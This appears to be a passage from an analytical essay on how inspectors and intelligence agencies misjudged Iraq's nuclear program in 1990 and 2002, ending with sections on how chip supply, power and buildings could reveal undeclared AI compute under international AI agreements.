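The photographs showed that Iraq was hiding a large amount of undeclared equipment. Newspapers also covered the chase, and Gallucci thinks this publicity brought UNSCOM political support and money. Intelligence agencies became more willing to help once they saw that inspectors would not give up when Iraq turned them back.

On 7 July Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it would be "appropriate to give an account" of what he called a peaceful nuclear program. The Iraq Inquiry, which quotes the letter, records that Iraq admitted enriching uranium with magnets, centrifuges and chemical methods. Iraq attributed its secrecy to the attack on the Osirak reactor. It argued that international guarantees had not protected its facilities, so it had turned to "self-reliance and the non-disclosure of information".

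The admission went well beyond anything in the photographs. Iraq disclosed its work on plutonium and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It also said where it had buried its equipment in the desert. Inspectors found that Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the equipment, but the iron of the magnets was too thick for the explosives.

Iraq still claimed to have complied with the NPT. Britain's representative rejected this at the IAEA, calling Iraq's first two declarations "seriously deficient" and the country "indisputably in breach of its NPT obligations". In August the Security Council banned Iraq from all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry, and demanded a full account of its weapons programs. Dillon and Baute say the discovery of the plutonium work was one of the reasons for the Council's action.

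The next teams checked what Iraq had declared. The fourth team, in July and August, questioned Iraqi staff closely and brought back a great deal of information, according to the IAEA's report. The Iraqis admitted deceiving the previous team at least once, but were reluctant to name their centrifuge suppliers. The team also visited Al Atheer, which Iraq said was a materials research center but which looked suitable for making and assembling bomb components.

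### The papers in Baghdad

Inspectors could not determine from buildings and machines whether Iraq had intended to make a bomb. A country can claim that it enriches uranium for reactor fuel, and most of the equipment at Al Atheer had other uses. Calculations for an implosion weapon have no peaceful explanation, so the inspectors looked for documents. PC-3 had been moving its records ahead of them since the inspections began, and they had found almost no documents at the sites they had visited.

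The sixth team, the largest so far with 45 members, arrived in September. The IAEA's director general told the Security Council that it was the first team sent to map the program by examining documents. Governments had supplied the addresses to inspect. At dawn on 23 September the inspectors entered a design center in Baghdad and found metal trunks full of technical reports, including design calculations for an implosion weapon and work on explosive lenses, neutron initiators and firing sets.

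Iraqi officials took the trunks by force and returned them early the next morning, after removing some of the contents. But some inspectors had hidden papers on themselves, including a progress report on Al Atheer for the first half of 1990. The report identified the site as the place where Iraq planned to develop and produce nuclear weapons. The inspectors also learned the name PC-3 from it.

The trunks held about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports that PC-3 had produced, or 83 percent. The missing reports were probably more revealing than average, because Iraqis had removed many papers before the inspectors arrived and took more during the night, and they had good reason to choose the most revealing ones. The missing 17 percent could therefore have contained much more than 17 percent of the important information.

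On 24 September the team found PC-3's personnel and purchasing records in buildings next to the headquarters of Iraq's internal security service. The buildings were across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. When the team came out with the documents, Iraqi guards refused to let it leave the parking lot.

The standoff lasted four days and was televised around the world. The inspectors read some of the documents to headquarters over the telephone and photographed others, so Iraq could no longer keep all the contents secret by holding the team. The team had brought its own food and water, and Gallucci thinks it could have stayed longer. Both sides eventually agreed to copy the documents together, and the team took about 70,000 pages to Vienna.

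Inspectors learned the program's structure, staff and suppliers from the documents, which also proved its purpose. The documents made other evidence easier to interpret too. Davis and Kay took Iraq's efforts to produce lithium-6, which can be turned into tritium, as a sign that it probably hoped to build boosted weapons later. Boosted weapons use a small amount of fusion to increase their yield.

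On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done weaponization research. A week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer for this work and for materials research, an admission the IAEA considered especially important. Baute, however, says that until the summer of 1995 Iraq denied Al Atheer was a weapons center. The two accounts are compatible, because Iraq maintained after October that its scientists had only been studying what a bomb would require in case the leadership ever decided to build one.

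### What came out in 1995

*The IAEA*, a 1993 article in *Arms Control Today*, credits the agency with identifying and destroying most of Iraq's potential to make nuclear weapons. The last of the highly enriched reactor fuel left the country in February 1994. But inspectors still did not know how far Iraq had got with the bomb itself, and they had contradictory indications of where the centrifuge team had worked.

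Hussein Kamel, who had overseen all of Iraq's programs for weapons of mass destruction, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz immediately invited the IAEA and UNSCOM to Baghdad. The Iraqi government claimed that Kamel had hidden information from the rest of the leadership and threatened scientists who might reveal it. Dillon and Baute write that the IAEA found this unlikely but chose not to argue, so that the Iraqis would keep talking.

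The Iraqis now admitted that they had set out to build a nuclear arsenal. They also disclosed the crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel and confirmed that the centrifuge team had worked at Rashdiya. At the end of the visit they took the inspectors to Kamel's chicken farm and showed them a large store of documents, which they presented as a discovery. Albright estimates that Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages after the defection, about seven times as many as inspectors had taken to Vienna in 1991.

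An optical disc, more valuable than most of the paper, appeared to contain all of PC-3's technical reports on weaponization. Inspectors also received important drawings from the group that had been developing the explosive lenses. According to FAS, the farm papers included several hundred pages on the involvement of Iraq's intelligence service in the nuclear program. With these and other documents, the IAEA had an almost complete set of the 1,574 reports.

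Inspectors interviewed Kamel in Jordan, but he added little to what Iraq had just told them about its nuclear work. His defection mattered mainly because Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal and wanted to disclose it before he could.

In four years of inspections, inspectors had not found the main centrifuge laboratory, which was on the edge of the city where they were based, or 17 tonnes of the special steel that Iraq had bought for rotors. Their checks had correctly shown that the reactor fuel was still there, but could not reveal that Iraq had planned to make a bomb from it.

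Some inspectors had suspected part of this. Davis and Kay warned in 1992 that Iraq might have a hidden centrifuge facility, because the materials it had imported were much more sophisticated than the centrifuges it handed over. They were right that Iraq was hiding a site, though it was a development center and not a working enrichment plant.

Baute argues that inspectors had "broadly uncovered" the extent of the program well before 1995. This is fair for the large plants, and later disclosures did not reveal another factory or a secret stock of bomb material. But it overstates what inspectors had found of the centrifuge program and the bomb design, which consisted largely of knowledge, drawings and small equipment that Iraq could hide far more easily than magnets weighing tens of tons.

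Until 1995 the inspectors also had trouble reaching the people who knew most. Bailey's *The UN Inspections in Iraq*, which draws on interviews with the first inspectors, reports that Iraq let only selected people deal with them. Baute says that before Kamel left, Iraq usually offered one spokesperson for each technical field, and that afterwards it gave access to all the relevant staff. Inspectors could then compare several people's memories with the documents.

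The IAEA also rejected Iraq's existing 74-page "full, final and complete" declaration. Over the next two years, Iraq produced a new version of more than 2,000 pages, including appendices. By July 1997, according to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, 34 teams had made 573 inspections, not counting routine monitoring. The IAEA's *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Director General* (1997) shows that five matters were still under discussion. The agency had said in October that the few remaining questions would not prevent it from monitoring Iraq effectively.

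### Why the new access worked

Iraq rarely volunteered anything important. It made its main admissions after inspectors had obtained strong evidence, or when Iraqi officials expected inspectors to get it soon.

| Date | Evidence inspectors had or would soon get | What Iraq admitted |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Photographs of the convoy and a defector's account | Enrichment with magnets, centrifuges and chemical methods |
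| October 1991 | Seized reports on bomb design | Research on weaponization, and Al Atheer's part in it |
| January 1992 | German information about centrifuge sales | The purchases, and the maraging steel |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel's expected testimony | The planned arsenal, the crash program and Rashdiya |

Iraqi admissions were therefore a poor guide to how much remained hidden, but they often revealed more than the evidence that had prompted them. The convoy had mostly carried equipment from Tarmiya, yet the July declaration also covered chemical enrichment and plutonium. Iraqi officials could not be sure what else the inspectors knew, and another false declaration might have brought harsher sanctions. Both concerns probably led them to disclose some things nobody had discovered.

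Gallucci says inspectors had to rely on intelligence to decide where to go because Iraq's declarations were false. Early leads were often wrong about a site's purpose, as at Tarmiya, but a visit could correct them. Davis and Kay describe inspectors repeatedly checking a lead, learning what evidence to look for, and returning to the same buildings and documents with better questions. At Al Atheer, the summer visit was inconclusive, but after the September documents identified the site, weapons experts on the seventh team could return and inspect it repeatedly.

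Arriving without notice also mattered. Iraq refused the inspectors entry at Fallujah, just as it had at Abu Ghraib, but this time the equipment was still inside when they arrived, so the Iraqis had to move it in front of them. In September the team had to act even faster, because papers are much easier to remove than magnets.

The inspectors had no armed escort in the field and depended on Iraqi forces for their safety. They could insist on access because the Security Council supported them and Iraq wanted the oil embargo lifted. Iraq had accepted the inspectors' rights only after losing a war, and Dillon and Baute describe those rights as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

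### Reforms for other countries

The IAEA could change what it looked for, though it could not give itself the same rights everywhere. At the end of 1993 its governing board asked for a proposal to strengthen safeguards, which became Programme 93+2. In recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the program's manager explains that the name referred to its planned lifetime, from 1993 until the 1995 conference on extending the NPT.

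Environmental sampling was one of the main additions. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory searches it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. A particle of enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work even after the equipment is gone. Baute says the method helped uncover Iraq's program and has since become one of the most effective tools of nuclear verification.

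From November 1992, inspectors also tested Iraq's main rivers and canals for traces of nuclear activity. These surveys could give some warning about sites nobody had thought to visit. But sampling works only where somebody has handled nuclear material. It would have found nothing at the empty centrifuge factory at Al Furat, and it cannot detect calculations for a bomb.

The IAEA also became more willing to use outside information. Baute says inspectors in Iraq received a "tremendous amount" of it from governments once they had shown they could handle secrets. Open publications and, from the end of 1999, commercial satellite images gave the agency information that did not depend on governments' goodwill. It now uses such images to prepare inspections around the world, although Baute warns that in Iraq they were far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was going on.

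The most important legal change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A state that does so has to declare more about its nuclear activities, including what the buildings on its nuclear sites are for, and give inspectors wider access to check. Baute argues that with such authority, the IAEA would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. He thinks it could also have compared Iraq's fuller declaration with open sources and reports from other governments, and recognized Iraq's intentions before the invasion of Kuwait.

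He is probably right about Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see the buildings next to the ones they already visited. The rest of his argument is less certain, because Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere, as it did with the centrifuge team in 1987, and the IAEA would then have needed a lead to the new site. Under the Protocol, a state also normally gets 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working. Two hours would have been enough for the whole convoy at Fallujah to get away.

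The Protocol binds only states that accept it, and a government planning a secret program has a reason to stay out. In 2001 Dillon and Baute complained that governments had been slow to adopt it and even slower to bring it into force. They thought it had to become universal, but feared that this might again happen too late.

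## How partial traces became a low estimate, and the opposite error of 2002

The evidence available in 1990 justified more caution than governments showed, though it could not have revealed Iraq's electromagnetic plants with any certainty. Analysts knew that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts and had tried to buy detonator capacitors, and they had two nuclear sites on their list. They inferred from this a small program with one enrichment method and no central direction. They made four separate mistakes, and correcting one would not have corrected the others.

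### Taking the visible route for the only one

Britain's JIC had good evidence from Iraq's purchases that the country was working on centrifuges, and it set its 1990 timetable as though Iraq was working on nothing else. The purchases didn't support that assumption. Export controls covered centrifuge parts, so a centrifuge program was likely to be discovered whatever else Iraq was doing.

Analysts also had reasons to expect a second method. During World War II, the United States had built several kinds of enrichment plant at once because nobody knew which would work. Iraq had already lost one route to a bomb when Israel destroyed Osirak. It was also prepared to deceive suppliers in several countries to get centrifuge parts, so it evidently wanted a bomb badly, which made another route more likely.

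The JIC considered diverted fuel and foreign suppliers, but the assessments quoted by the Committee of Privy Counsellors mention no other way of enriching uranium. They state that the dates assumed no significant foreign help. They give no similar warning about the enrichment method, so nothing prompted readers to ask how the dates would change if Iraq was building a different kind of plant.

The mistake hindered the search for enrichment work, because people were looking for centrifuges. It had little effect on the accuracy of the JIC's estimated date, because the electromagnetic plant was running late.

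### Judging calutrons by their wartime record

Davis and Kay call the failure to consider EMIS a major intelligence error, and blame the IAEA and independent experts as well as the intelligence agencies. Even after inspectors began to understand what had been built, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had staked so much on such an unpromising method.

Davis and Kay think the experts went wrong partly because they ignored modern improvements such as computerized controls. That explanation is incomplete, because Iraq had not yet achieved those gains at Tarmiya. In their best month, its eight separators each produced uranium-235 at a rate of about nine grams a year, while Oak Ridge's averaged about 83 grams of weapons-grade uranium. An analyst who assumed 1945 performance would have overestimated the output of the machines Iraq had.

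A more basic mistake was judging calutrons by their efficiency. Efficiency mattered to the United States, which wanted material for many bombs and had a cheaper process available. Iraq needed only about 20 kilograms of enriched uranium for its first implosion weapon. If Iraq had filled both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and their 140 large separators had performed only as well as Oak Ridge's, they would have made about 11.6 kilograms a year, or enough for one bomb every 21 months. Oak Ridge used some partly enriched feed, which raised its output, but even half its rate would have given Iraq enough for a bomb in about three and a half years.

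The method's poor reputation also helped Iraq, because it had led the United States to publish the research and kept analysts from looking for calutrons.

### What silence was worth

According to *Case Study*, the Robb-Silberman commission's chapter on Iraq, American analysts did not expect an Iraqi weapon sooner because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. The commission summarizes their reasoning in one sentence, and the original paper may have been more careful. As summarized, the argument works only if analysts would probably have detected such a program if one had existed.

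An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden second route to bomb material. If there is no such route, there is a 95 percent chance of hearing nothing about one, with the other 5 percent allowing for false alarms. The analyst then hears nothing. The new probability of a hidden route is

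P = (0.10 × s) / (0.10 × s + 0.90 × 0.95)

where s is the chance that a real second route would stay unseen. If s is 5 percent, the probability falls from 10 percent to under 1 percent, and the analyst can reasonably stop worrying. If s is 60 percent, it falls only to about 7 percent. At 90 percent, it barely moves, ending at 9.5 percent.

In 1990 analysts were likely to miss a second route, because none of the usual sources, from export controls to IAEA inspections, was well placed to reveal one. The lack of reports about one should therefore have barely changed their suspicions.

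Because Iraq spread the program's orders among several ministries, a well-run, centrally coordinated secret organization would have looked from abroad much like a few unconnected projects.

### Estimating the whole from the visible part

American planners began the air war with two nuclear targets, and inspectors later found 21 facilities. Two known sites would suggest a total of four if outsiders can see half of what exists, or 20 if they can see a tenth. The estimate therefore depends on the share of sites that outsiders can see, which nobody seems to have worked out.

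Analysts had some reason to think the fraction was small. Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles had already surprised Western experts, and its biological weapons did so later. Before the war, according to *Case Study*, American agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agents, but Iraq eventually declared 30,165 liters.

Analysts sometimes guessed too high. In November 1990 the JIC briefly estimated, on the basis of a single report, that Iraq held 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Shortly before the war it cut the estimate to between 6,000 and 10,000 tonnes. The Committee of Privy Counsellors explains that the JIC based the second estimate on a plant capacity of 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and assumed two years of full production. Iraq later said it had made only 3,859 tonnes over the whole program and had used most of that against Iran. UN inspectors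 could not fully verify the figure, but if it is even roughly right, the JIC had overestimated the stockpile several times over. This error attracted much less attention than the nuclear underestimate.

### Collection, analysis, deception or politics

Explanations of the 1990 failure differ mainly over whom to blame. One is that governments had too little information. The JIC wrote in July 1991 of "our lack of intelligence about the Iraqi nuclear programme". This explains why governments missed details such as the number of separators in the hall at Tarmiya, which analysts could not have worked out by reasoning alone. But it doesn't explain why the agencies gave fairly narrow ranges of possibilities, since a shortage of information is a reason to give wide ones.

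Davis and Kay put more weight on analysis, criticizing experts for overlooking EMIS. Their criticism is persuasive because an analyst could have written, without any new source, that Iraq might be using a second enrichment method, that calutrons were one possibility, and that nobody was looking for them.

After the war, American agencies stressed Iraqi deception. Iraq did deceive people, which helps explain why evidence was missing, but not why analysts found its absence reassuring. Much of the secrecy also worked only because outsiders were not thinking of calutrons. The agencies found it more comfortable to blame Iraqi cunning than their own reasoning, and doing so led them to expect concealment next time.

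Davis and Kay also offer a political explanation, pointing to the American tilt toward Iraq during its war with Iran and to annoyance at the IAEA with Israel after the Osirak raid. Erkman and colleagues suspect that Western governments knew about the program. If friendship with Iraq had been holding the estimates down, they should have jumped after August 1990, when Iraq became an enemy, but the American agencies and the JIC kept their long-term dates. Politics could still have mattered earlier, by giving intelligence services less reason to recruit sources in Iraq.

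Limited intelligence collection and Iraqi secrecy therefore best explain why analysts did not know about the calutrons, and political reluctance may have contributed to the limited collection. Poor analysis explains why analysts found the lack of evidence so reassuring.

### After 1991

Inspectors' discoveries soon changed how analysts treated a lack of information. In July 1991 the JIC received a report that Iraq had already made enough material for one bomb. The JIC rightly doubted that Iraq could have done so by the route the report described, but added that it could not rule out that Iraq had more material than the JIC had believed. This caution was sensible, because Iraq had admitted a few days earlier to a whole industry nobody had known about.

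American agencies remained cautious after the program ended. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and that its ability to restart the program had declined from then on. In 1994, the American agencies' joint nuclear committee, the JAEIC, judged that Iraq's government was determined to rebuild the program in secret. The committee expected Iraq to choose centrifuges and work hard to hide them from inspectors, although it did not think rebuilding had begun.

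By October 1997 the JAEIC estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. It had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but six years had passed since the war, and it could not be certain whether the starting point "was in the past or future". Taken literally, the estimate meant that Iraq could be anywhere from almost finished making the material to seven years away.

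After UN inspectors left in December 1998, Iraq had more opportunity to cheat and outsiders had less chance of noticing. In December 2000, American agencies still reported no major steps by Iraq to rebuild its nuclear program. That month, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought Iraq would need at least five years to build a weapon, even with trade sanctions as the only obstacle.

In May 2001 the JIC wrote that it had no clear intelligence on the nuclear program. It judged, but could not confirm, that Iraq was researching enrichment. It also stated that Iraq had recalled its nuclear scientists in 1998. That claim came from two new human sources, neither with direct, current knowledge, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the JIC had given their reports too much weight.

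### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. The agencies obtained samples, which were 81 millimeters across, from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA thought Iraq most likely wanted the tubes as centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department thought they were probably bodies for an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that Iraq already made. UN rules barred Iraq from having tubes of this alloy wider than 75 millimeters, so Iraq had a reason to be secretive about the order whichever use it intended.

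The agencies were still arguing in September 2002, when a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) within three weeks. Such estimates normally take several months. The JAEIC tried several times to meet about the tubes beforehand but never did.

The NIE of October 2002 stated, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear weapons program, meaning it was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. Most agencies thought Iraq would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it, though probably not before 2007 to 2009. The agencies disagreed about the reasons for these judgments.

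| Agency | Purpose of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, supported by the National Security Agency and the imagery agency | Centrifuges | Yes, mainly because of the tubes |
| Energy Department | Probably rockets | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably rockets | At most a limited effort |

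Readers could not tell from the phrase "most agencies" how weak this agreement was. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said they would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department, which knew the most about centrifuges, rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other evidence that the CIA and DIA considered insufficient on its own.

The commission found that other evidence very thin. Iraq had tried to buy magnets and balancing machines, which have many uses, and had brought some of its nuclear staff back together. The NIE stated that many of the people meant to work at a new magnet factory came from the old centrifuge program, but they had worked on EMIS. The Energy Department also gave weight to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. These reports came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7,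 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA recognized the forgery as soon as it examined the papers. American officials had received them in October 2002, but the CIA didn't check them until months later.

### Rockets or rotors

Existing records showed that the tubes suited Iraq's rockets. In 1996 Iraq had told the IAEA that it used this alloy in its 81-millimeter rockets, and the tubes in those rockets had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. At least 14 countries had used the alloy in rockets. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, still judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its analysts later told the commission that they had not known the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian rocket it copied, or comparable American rockets.

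The CIA relied on the Army center's opinion. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket, but the agency turned the idea down in early September 2002. It saw no need for the specifications because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

It was harder to judge whether the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges built from them could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's prewar prototype, which had a carbon-fiber rotor, had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking nuclear weapons with centrifuges had ever run so many.

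The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was old and inefficient. The argument had some basis, since analysts in 1990 had wrongly assumed that Iraq would never choose an outdated method such as the calutron. That mistake was a reason to consider old centrifuge designs, but it did not make the tubes any better as rotors. Iraq had also failed to make its earlier metal-rotor machine work and had dropped it in 1989.

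Other details seemed more suspicious than they were. The CIA and DIA took the very precise manufacturing requirements as a sign of centrifuge use. But the requirements were looser than those Iraq had previously specified for centrifuges, and turning the tubes into rotors would have meant cutting into the precise surfaces Iraq had paid for. The NIE described the price of up to $17.50 a tube as high, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances.

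In January 2003, CIA contractors spun some tubes, and the first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA questioned the method, and the contractors issued corrected results that convinced the CIA but not the Energy Department. Questioning a test is legitimate, but the CIA does not seem to have been equally demanding about evidence that supported its view.

Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this when it briefed policymakers. That was the wrong point to stress, because a country that made 81-millimeter rockets was very likely to want 81-millimeter tubes whether or not it had a secret centrifuge plant.

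After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign of a centrifuge design with an 81-millimeter rotor and concluded that the rocket program best explained the tube order. But earlier Iraqi rockets had used less precise tubes, and shortly before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still seeking precise ones abroad. The group attributed these inconsistencies to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. Engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets had tightened the specifications without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. This explanation is believable, but no one could have expected analysts in 2002 to guess all of it.

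### Evidence that could count only one way

The commission objected that analysts' suspicion of Iraq had become a presumption. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear program before and had obstructed inspectors for years. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army center called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took a similar view. Analysts could then treat evidence for rockets as evidence of Iraqi deception, and so as support for centrifuges. The commission judged that this had made the centrifuge theory almost impossible to disprove.

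The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program, and they had no such source. The commission concluded that the analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

This reasoning has limits. Suppose Iraq's concealment was perfect, so that a real program would never be detected. With the invented numbers used earlier, hearing nothing would then raise the probability of a program from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent, and only because a country without a program would sometimes set off a false alarm. Good concealment can make silence almost worthless as evidence, but it cannot make silence a sign of guilt. Iraq's statement about rockets was similar, since Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was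 true.

Analysts in 2002 also mistook an increase in surveillance for an increase in Iraqi activity. From 2001 through 2002, the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in Iraq and began photographing ammunition depots that it had not covered regularly before. Chemical weapons analysts did not know this, so when they saw more trucks, they inferred that the program was growing. Analysts in 1990 had made the opposite error, inferring that the nuclear program was small because they had seen few nuclear sites. Both groups needed to know how much of Iraq their sources were covering.

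Analysts also tended to build on earlier judgments without repeating the doubts attached to them, which the commission called "layering". The President's daily intelligence briefings made this worse because they were short and had alarming headlines. They also returned to the same subject repeatedly, which gave an impression of fresh confirmation even when the reports had the same source.

The British were somewhat more cautious about the tubes. The JIC thought they would suit a centrifuge after some modification, but said it had no definitive intelligence that they were for the nuclear program. The Committee of Privy Counsellors considered British nuclear assessments generally better than those on chemical and biological weapons. But it found an "over-reaction to previous errors" in the assessments as a whole, because past underestimates had influenced analysts longer than past overestimates.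 It recommended studying both kinds of error.

### The dispute over political pressure

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment. The analysts it interviewed all said they had believed what they wrote. But the commission described a climate in which war seemed inevitable and some analysts felt that dissent would be unwelcome. Two CIA analysts who pressed for corrections after the invasion said their managers had made them leave the agency's weapons analysis center.

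The Energy Department's position is the hardest fact to reconcile with the commission's finding. One of the department's analysts denied any political pressure, yet told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". Perhaps nobody gave an order, but the analyst's explanation makes it hard to believe that politics played no part in the department's judgment.

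The commission also had no mandate to examine how policymakers used intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Patterns* (2004) focuses on that question, comparing the estimates with official statements and inspectors' findings. According to Carnegie, American estimates were generally cautious and accurate until 2002, then changed too sharply for poor analytical technique to be the only reason. Officials went further in public by dropping the remaining qualifications.

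*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic chapter on American intelligence and Iraq, traces the political influence to the end of the 1991 war. After the Soviet threat faded, the Pentagon needed new adversaries to justify large forces, and Iraq became the model for them. From the mid-1990s Washington also wanted to remove Saddam. In this account, American agencies never seriously considered that the IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear program, because that conclusion did not suit the policy. The chapter acknowledges that many of the relevant documents are still secret.

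These two criticisms are hard to combine. If politics had distorted intelligence since 1991, we would not expect the estimates to have been as sound until 2002 as the Carnegie Endowment says they were. On the nuclear program, the record mostly supports Carnegie, since at the end of 2000 the agencies were still reporting no firm evidence of rebuilding. But they were unwilling to conclude that the program was over, and political distortion or the shock of 1991 could explain that reluctance equally well.

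The CIA's mistake about the tubes began in the spring of 2001, before the attacks of September 11 and well before the administration made its public case for war. Pressure for war is therefore unlikely to have caused the original error. It better explains why the error survived strong technical objections and why doubts disappeared from public statements. In Britain, the government's dossier of September 2002 likewise left out the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence supported some of its judgments.

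UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found little. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that neither policymakers nor intelligence agencies reassessed the evidence in early 2003 as these results came in. The inspectors could now visit suspected sites, and by the Energy Department's figures, a plant using the tubes would have needed at least 10,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. Inspectors were much less likely to miss such a plant than analysts in 1990 were to miss Tarmiya, so when they found none, the estimate should have fallen considerably.

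## Physical traces of hidden AI work: chips, power and buildings

People who study international agreements on AI ask whether a government could run a large project in secret and how much of it outsiders would see, much as analysts once asked about Iraq. They use the term "undeclared compute" for AI chips or data centers whose existence, owner or use outsiders do not know. A secret AI project would need chips, electricity and a place to house the chips, rather than the uranium and magnets Iraq's program needed.

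### Why training leaves traces

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model's output fits its training data. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers run thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them in one place with very fast connections. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the building's cooling system has to remove.

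Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, on 16,384 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. The cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, so a large training run also needs technicians close by. A data center needs roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, so Meta's cluster probably drew between 16 and 25 megawatts (MW).

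Outsiders can use these needs to estimate the maximum size of a hidden project. They can use chip records to estimate the most hardware it could own, and its electricity supply to estimate how many chips it could run at once. The size of a building and its cooling equipment limit how much hardware one site could hold.

### Chip makers and their customers

The supply of AI chips is much easier to watch than that of magnet iron. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins AI chips to their memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today.

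Iraq could order rough castings from ordinary foundries and finish them in its own workshops, but no country can do that with an AI chip. AI chips are more like Iraq's centrifuge parts, which few companies made and export controls covered. But a centrifuge rotor has essentially one use, while thousands of companies buy AI chips for ordinary business. Outsiders can therefore use a chip order to estimate how much computing a buyer could do, but they can learn very little from it about what the buyer intends.

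The concentration of suppliers also limits what China can make for itself. Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles data on AI, estimates that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will keep Huawei's 2026 output below 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Outsiders know less about Huawei's production than about Nvidia's sales, but even if Huawei made twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, its output would still be below 8 percent of Nvidia's.

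Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. American export controls bar Chinese buyers from the best ones, and smugglers have responded much as Iraq's buyers did, by routing goods through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents in computing power by the end of 2025. It estimates all smuggling to China, including undetected cases, at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

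Epoch AI's range is wide, but publishing one improves on 1990, when analysts did not estimate how much of Iraq's program they were missing. Epoch AI treats the known cases as close to a minimum. If its central estimate is right, investigators and journalists have found less than half of the smuggled chips.

Trade statistics provide another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If we assume for illustration that a server costs $40,000 for each H100's worth of computing, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 80,000 H100s. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Still, an analyst can find it without an informant. The Iraqi magnet order that passed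 through a European intermediary left a similar trail, but the inspectors followed it only after they had seen the magnets.

### Are a million chips missing?

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten use chip records to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They start with a world total of 20.2 million leading AI chips and subtract those with a known owner.

| Group | Millions | Share of total |
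|---|---|---|
| Large companies identified by name | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese buyers, through official channels | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| World total | 20.2 | 100% |

They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

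The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

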